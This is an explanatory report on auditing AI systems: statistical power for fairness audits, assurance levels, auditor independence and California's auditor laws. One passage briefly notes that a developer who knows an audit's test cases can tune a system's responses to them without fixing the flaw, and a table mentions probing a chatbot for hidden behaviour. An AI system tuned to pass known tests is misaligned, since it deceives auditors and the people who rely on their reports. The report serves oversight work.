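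In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), Cen, Karthik and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer resources. An expert trains as few as seven small models, each with a different balance between accuracy and fairness, then fits a curve to the results and extends it to estimate what a model as large as the employer's could achieve. The expert needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data its developer used, but not the model itself. Cen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, so an expert would still have to show that it works on real applications.

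### How many people an audit needs

The number of people in each group limits what an audit of selection rates can find. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real gap of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] ÷ (s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' true selection rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For rates of 50% and 40%, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

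| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 0.50 | 55 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1,560 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | 3,200 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. The last row matters for competitive jobs because the same impact ratio is much harder to detect when the tool passes few people.

#### What a sample of 30 can show

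With 30 people per group, an auditor would detect a difference between pass rates of 50% and 40% only about 12% of the time. If the tool passed 15 people from one group, the gap would be statistically significant only if it passed seven or fewer from the other. The impact ratio isn't reliable at this size either. Even if everyone in both groups had a 50% chance of passing, the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance more than a third of the time. Bommasani and colleagues' minimum of 30 applicants of known race per position excludes the least informative cases, but results for small positions are still unreliable.

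A sample of 30 can still reveal an extreme gap, such as 50% against 18%. It can also show that something rarely happens. If the auditor draws 30 rejected applications at random and finds from the logs that nobody opened any of them, recruiters very probably opened fewer than one in ten of all rejected applications.

A small employer with 30 applicants a year from each group would need almost 13 years to reach 385. It could combine its records with those of other employers if they were all hiring for the same job with the same version and cut-off. The auditor could also submit hundreds of pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, such as a career break. This tests only the chosen detail, so it would miss a gap that comes from real differences in applicants' work histories.

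#### Combinations of race and sex

Suppose Black women make up 6% of a job's applicants. Even with a very large comparison group, the auditor needs about 190 Black women to detect the gap between 50% and 40%. That requires more than 3,000 applicants in total, more than the average position in the Pymetrics data attracted.

New York City requires figures for such combinations, but its rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data (*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, 2025). *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this can exclude Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, whom the law is supposed to protect.

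For the smallest groups, even the largest possible gap may not be enough to rule out chance, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all three members of a group one time in eight by chance. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs with five people and 95% with 120. When a test finds no gap in a small group, that paper recommends treating the result as unresolved and examining the decision process instead, including the features the tool uses. This is better than dropping the group from the report, because readers can see that the question is still open.

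This problem is harder in clinical audits, because only patients with the condition count towards sensitivity. To tell a sensitivity of 60% from one of 50%, the hospital group again needs 385 patients with sepsis in each subgroup. At its community hospital, where 2% of patients develop sepsis, it would need 19,250 patients per subgroup to find that many. In the clinical data used for *KAISEN* (2026), the median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

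Small samples also make a verdict fragile. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different computing set-ups. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the limit changed, while none of the other 43 did.

### Why the auditor should choose or check the test data

An audit can include enough cases and still test the wrong ones, as Pymetrics' check on a reference group did. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change how the system responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

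Missing records can distort the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose the vendor's export leaves out incomplete applications, and 100 of the hospital group's 500 Black applicants had a missing form and were rejected. Leaving them out raises the interview rate for Black applicants from 21% to 26%, and the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.875. An auditor who compares the number of records in the export with the hospital group's own count would notice that applicants are missing.

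*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* notes that New York's law lets companies use data from any place and period, and recommends limiting audits to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city. The criteria of Lam and colleagues are stricter about test data, and require a company that uses it to explain why, show that it has too few historical records, and disclose how it collected the test data.

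The auditor should draw the sample from the full records instead of accepting one the vendor has prepared. If the auditor writes test cases, the vendor shouldn't see them beforehand.

### What to bargain for

| Question | Ask first for | Easiest to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool pass groups at different rates? | Every decision for each job, with applicants' race and sex | Weights |
| Does an insurer approve groups at different rates? | A larger sample, or customers' own answers about race | Weights |
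| Does a clinical tool fail some patients? | Local patients' outcomes and unlimited queries | Weights |
| Could a fairer model do the job? | Test data, a sample of training data and some computing power | The contested model |
| Are the vendor's answers real? | Scores and intermediate values, or tests on the live system | Queries beyond the first few hundred |
| Does a chatbot have a hidden behaviour? | Freedom to query it in unusual ways, then its internals | More routine test questions |

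Errors in inferred race increase the amount of data an insurance audit needs. If random errors mislabel 20% of each of two equally large groups, approval rates of 50% and 40% appear as 48% and 42%. The auditor then needs about 1,075 people per group, instead of 385, to detect the gap. More accurate race labels could therefore save the auditor more work than any access to the model's internals.

For the résumé ranker, the hospital group should press for the score of every application and permission to submit unlimited test CVs. Both are easy for the vendor to provide and reveal much less of its technology than sharing the model's weights would. If the vendor refuses to provide scores, the auditor can still compare pass rates, but should insist on running the tests through the same system that recruiters use.

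## What an audit report can conclude and who checks the auditors

Once the hospital group's auditor has the scores and records for the résumé ranker, they have to decide how strong a conclusion the evidence supports. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer, and AI auditors borrow many of their terms.

### How evidence becomes an opinion

ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. The auditor needs evidence that is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who use the report.

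Suppose the ranker screened 600 applicants for ward-nurse jobs between January and June 2026, and passed 150 of 300 White applicants and 138 of 300 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.92, which meets the agreed criterion of at least 0.8. If 19 of the Black applicants recorded as passing had really failed, the true ratio would be below 0.8 and the conclusion would be wrong. One or two wrong records would be immaterial.

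The auditor draws 30 of those 138 records at random, compares them with the vendor's original logs and finds no errors. If 19 of the 138 had been wrong, the chance of missing them all would have been less than 1%, so this check is probably sufficient. The check doesn't cover rejected applicants who are missing from the data, so the auditor has to look for them separately.

Materiality is harder to settle for AI audits than for audits of company accounts, whose main readers are investors and lenders. An error that affects three applicants may not matter to a manager deciding whether to renew the ranker's contract, but it would matter to those applicants. The auditor should therefore state in advance whose decisions the report is meant to inform.

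### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion in positive form ("in our opinion, the ranker met the criterion"). For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion in negative form ("nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the ranker failed the criterion"). The standard does not define either level as a percentage, and neither level guarantees that the conclusion is correct.

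For limited assurance on the ranker, the auditor might ask staff how they keep records, compare the data with monthly totals and recalculate the ratio. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also trace records to the original logs, rerun the ranker on past applications and check whether anyone could have changed the cut-off without leaving a record.

Readers can easily mistake the negative wording "nothing has come to our attention" for a finding that the system has no problems. An auditor who barely looked could write the same words, so the report should list the work the auditor did.

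Financial auditors use other wording when something is wrong. They issue a qualified opinion to accept the subject "except for" a stated problem, an adverse opinion to reject it, and a disclaimer when they cannot get enough evidence to form an opinion. If another 400 nurses had applied without giving their race, the hospital group's auditor might have to disclaim an opinion on the ranker's treatment of racial groups.

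### What the same findings do and don't support

The ratio of 0.92 describes what happened to 600 people. It is a less certain guide to how the ranker treats applicants in general, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 1.09. Checking the records further would not narrow that interval. If the pass rates stayed the same, the auditor would need about 430 applicants in each group for the whole interval to lie above 0.8.

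| Possible sentence in the report | Do the findings support it? |
|---|---|
| "We found no breach of the 0.8 limit in the 600 applications we tested." | Yes |
| "In our opinion, the impact ratio for Black applicants in this period was 0.92." | Yes, if the auditor has done the work for reasonable assurance |
| "The ranker will meet the limit next year." | No, because the interval extends below 0.8 and the tool or the applicants may change |
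| "The ranker does not discriminate." | No, because the auditor did not test for gaps by sex, age or disability |
| "The ranker is fair." | No, because nobody has turned "fair" into a criterion |

The auditor could not justify the last sentence even after testing every legally protected group. The ranker might still reject good nurses who had taken career breaks, or its scores might have nothing to do with nursing. People also disagree about whether a fair tool should pass each group at the same rate or make mistakes about each group at the same rate.

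Clients prefer broader conclusions, as HireVue's press release showed, so the limits belong in the opinion itself. The hospital group's auditor could write: "In our opinion, version 4.2 of the ranker met the 0.8 criterion for Black and White applicants to ward-nurse jobs from January to June 2026. We did not test other groups or jobs, or whether the scores predict performance." Even if a press officer cut the second sentence, the first would still be accurate.

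### What a report must disclose

California's AB 1405, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets a legal minimum for some audit reports. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a report must include:

- the audit's scope and objectives;
- the results and the documents needed to support them;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the client followed its own safety standards, as far as they fall within the scope;
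- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law.

The requirement to disclose gaps is the most useful, because if a vendor refuses to hand over scores, the client will at least see the refusal in the report.

The list does not explicitly include the software version, its settings or the period the data cover. A good report would include these and state who paid for the audit, who chose its scope and whether the client asked for changes to the draft.

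#### When a report goes out of date

A fixed validity period, such as New York City's one-year limit, is easy to check, but a vendor can replace the model the day after the audit. The report should also name the changes that would make it invalid. For the ranker, these might be a new version, a different cut-off or its use for another job. A change in who applies also matters but is harder to notice.

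A small update doesn't always require a full new audit. The vendor could run the new version on the same 600 applications while the auditor watches. If no decisions changed, the old result would probably still hold for similar applicants. If 25 of the 138 Black applicants who had passed now failed and nothing else changed, the impact ratio would fall to 0.75 and the old opinion would no longer describe the tool in use.

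### Who has power over the auditor

In most commercial audits, the client negotiates the scope, chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether anyone else sees the report. The auditor has reason to be lenient, because the client can hire someone else next year.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment that compared this system with a reformed one. Under the reform, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

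Auditors in the usual system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Those in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat measurements. AI auditors face much the same pressure from paying clients, though their work is harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney.

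| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An outside body checks the auditor's competence and procedures | The client still chooses and pays |
| Rotation | No auditor depends on one client for many years | Each new auditor must learn the system, and still wants the fee |
| Regulator-appointed auditors | The client can't shop for a lenient auditor | A regulator needs money, staff and legal powers |
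| Mandatory publication | Outsiders can find mistakes and compare reports | The scope can still be narrow |

Financial auditing already uses several of these remedies. The EU generally requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, unless national rules allow an extension. The United States requires only the lead partners to change, every five years. State insurance examinations are the closest to having regulator-appointed auditors, since the insurer doesn't choose the examiner.

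Having a regulator appoint the auditor is the most direct way to address the client's power over the auditor, and the Gujarat experiment supports it. Where no law requires this, an auditor can still negotiate a contractual right to publish and, as Pymetrics' auditors did, a fee paid before the findings are known. Accreditation also helps, but mainly by screening out incompetent auditors.

### Why a certified company can sell a bad product

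National accreditation bodies check certification bodies, which in turn check companies. For AI, companies are certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certifications, including the competence of their auditors. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

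Suppose the ranker's vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It has a written policy on bias, a manager in charge and a yearly test. This year's test finds an impact ratio of 0.6 for one job, so the manager records the result and plans a correction. The vendor may well keep its certificate because its procedures worked as intended, even though the ranker will keep rejecting applicants at unequal rates until the vendor corrects it.

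To prevent this confusion, the general standard forbids companies from putting a management-system certification mark on a product. An employer that sees the certificate in a sales brochure should ask for test results on the tool itself. The certificate is still somewhat useful, because a certified vendor is more likely to have kept the records an auditor needs.

#### Making auditing a profession

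The UK government's 2025 assurance roadmap considers how to raise the quality of assurance firms. For now, it favours certifying or registering the people who do the work over accrediting their firms, partly because technical standards are still developing. The government planned to bring together interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

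A qualification could help a hospital tell a competent auditor from a persuasive one. But an auditor bound by a code of ethics can still work for a firm that needs the client's money, and a voluntary code gives a client no reason to accept a wider scope. *Going pro?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 study of professionalisation, likewise treats it as only part of what the field needs. A qualification could also exclude people who are good at finding harms by talking to patients or rejected applicants, if the exam mostly tests statistics.

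### California's two laws on AI auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day. Both laws regulate AI auditors, but neither requires a company to have its AI audited, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

#### The auditor registry

AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters, the law defines such an audit as one of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" implemented for an AI system and needed to comply with state law.

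An earlier version of the definition, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), covered only audits required by state statute. Under that version, the registry would have applied to few audits. As of 1 July 2026, California had enacted no bill requiring independent audits of AI systems, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final definition also covers audits that companies commission voluntarily.

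The law's scope is still unclear. If the hospital group had a site in California, an audit of the controls that keep its ranker within state discrimination law would probably count. A check of whether its AI scribe leaves out allergies might not, unless a state law required controls on such omissions. An auditor who only calculates impact ratios could also argue that this tests results, not "internal controls", in which case some of the most important work would fall outside the law. The agency may adopt regulations, and the law's scope would be a good subject for them.

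To register, auditors must list the California laws they audit under, any certifications they hold, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy. They don't have to pass an exam or show a minimum amount of experience, though the law requires them to assign people who are collectively competent. The state must say on the registry that registration is not an endorsement.

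The independence rules allow the client to pay a reasonable fee but bar auditors from evaluating their own work or having an interest that could impair their objectivity. Anyone who had a major role in the subject of the audit while employed by the client can't audit it for 12 months. But the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can join the client as soon as their work is finished. The 2025 version in AGORA barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

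Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. These standards are more developed than any that AI auditors have. But an accountancy licence is poor evidence that someone can test a sepsis model, so a client should still ask who will do the technical work.

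Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The law does not provide for routine inspections of auditors' work, so the registry depends on complaints, a weakness that New York City's enforcement has also shown. The auditor's own staff are best placed to complain, because the auditor must give the report to the client but need not publish it.

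#### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher status, that of independent verification organisation (IVO). The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it.

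The criteria must consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company can therefore use the audit in its defence, but can't rely on it to end the lawsuit.

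An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two tiers of safety standards. The legislature removed the commission on 24 August and, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), last amended the bill two days later. Several arguments for and against the bill no longer apply because they concern that commission.

#### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of the bill argued that someone has to define a competent auditor before lawmakers can sensibly require audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, wrote that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced AI. Fathom sponsored the bill, and supporters included Eticas, an algorithm auditing firm that could gain business from the law.

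The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Workday, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed both bills. In Business Software Alliance's *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* (2026), it objected that the state was creating an auditing regime before the infrastructure to support it existed. Its fuller case against SB 813, a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026) dated 25 August, makes four main points:

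- California should decide which uses of AI need outside audits before it designates auditors.
- The bill doesn't require applicants to have any minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods.
- State criteria could diverge from international standards.
- Because courts may consider an audit, companies could feel pressure to buy one defensively, even though audits are voluntary.

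The Business Software Alliance prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves. It made a similar case against the earlier AB 1405, doubting that the auditing field would be ready by 2027 (Business Software Alliance, 2025). The legislature later moved the registry's start to 2029.

The point about qualifications is the strongest, and the last amendments did not resolve it. A state title will impress customers and juries despite any website disclaimer, so a weak IVO could do more damage than a weak auditor without the title. The agency therefore has reason to set demanding criteria by 2028, as the law allows.

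The claim that the law is premature is less convincing. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed AB 1405, arguing in part that AI auditors lacked standards and professional accountability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this as evidence that the lack of a framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits. If legislators waited for the profession to mature before regulating auditors, and companies opposed audits until it did, both regulation and audits might never happen.

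The worry about defensive audits is reasonable but hard to assess. The act rules out liability based solely on failure to follow one of its standards, but it doesn't prevent someone from telling a jury that a company chose not to have an audit.

### Whether audits change anything

Audits of facial analysis software provide the clearest evidence that AI audits can change products. In 2018, researchers published error rates showing that software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' updated products and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

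The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Their products still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This suggests that public exposure prompted the improvements at the other companies, although companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Both audits used the same photographs, so part of the gain could reflect work on that test.

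Results like these are not typical. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed work by academics, journalists, regulators, civil society groups, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. An audit's effect depended on its design and on the institutions around it, including whether anyone had the power to act on the findings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives an older example. American Airlines ran a booking system that put its own flights at the top of the results. Its president openly defended the practice to Congress, and it took regulation to address the bias.

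Nobody can say how often private audits work, because most are confidential. HireVue changed how it scored short answers after its audit, so a commercial audit can lead to a fix. But companies are more likely to publicise an audit that went well, and a client that fixes a problem quietly may never mention the audit. There also appears to be no experiment on AI auditors like the one in Gujarat.

Defenders of today's audits argue that even imperfect ones give auditors experience, prompt companies to start keeping records and help lawmakers learn which rules work. Anthropic took this view of testing for advanced AI in 2024, arguing that the way to find suitable standards was to prototype a testing regime and "generate evidence about it". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this passage.

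New York City's experience supports this defence up to a point. Although its audits were often poor, employers had to publish them, so researchers could count the miscalculated ratios and show what the rules had missed. But applicants had little protection in the meantime, and the city has still not changed its method of calculation.

Publication matters because other auditors can't learn from a mistake in a report they never see. Illinois's new law on the largest AI developers requires yearly independent audits, and the bill that its legislature passed makes developers publish summaries of the findings. California will collect IVOs' descriptions of their methods, but a registered auditor's report can stay in the client's files.
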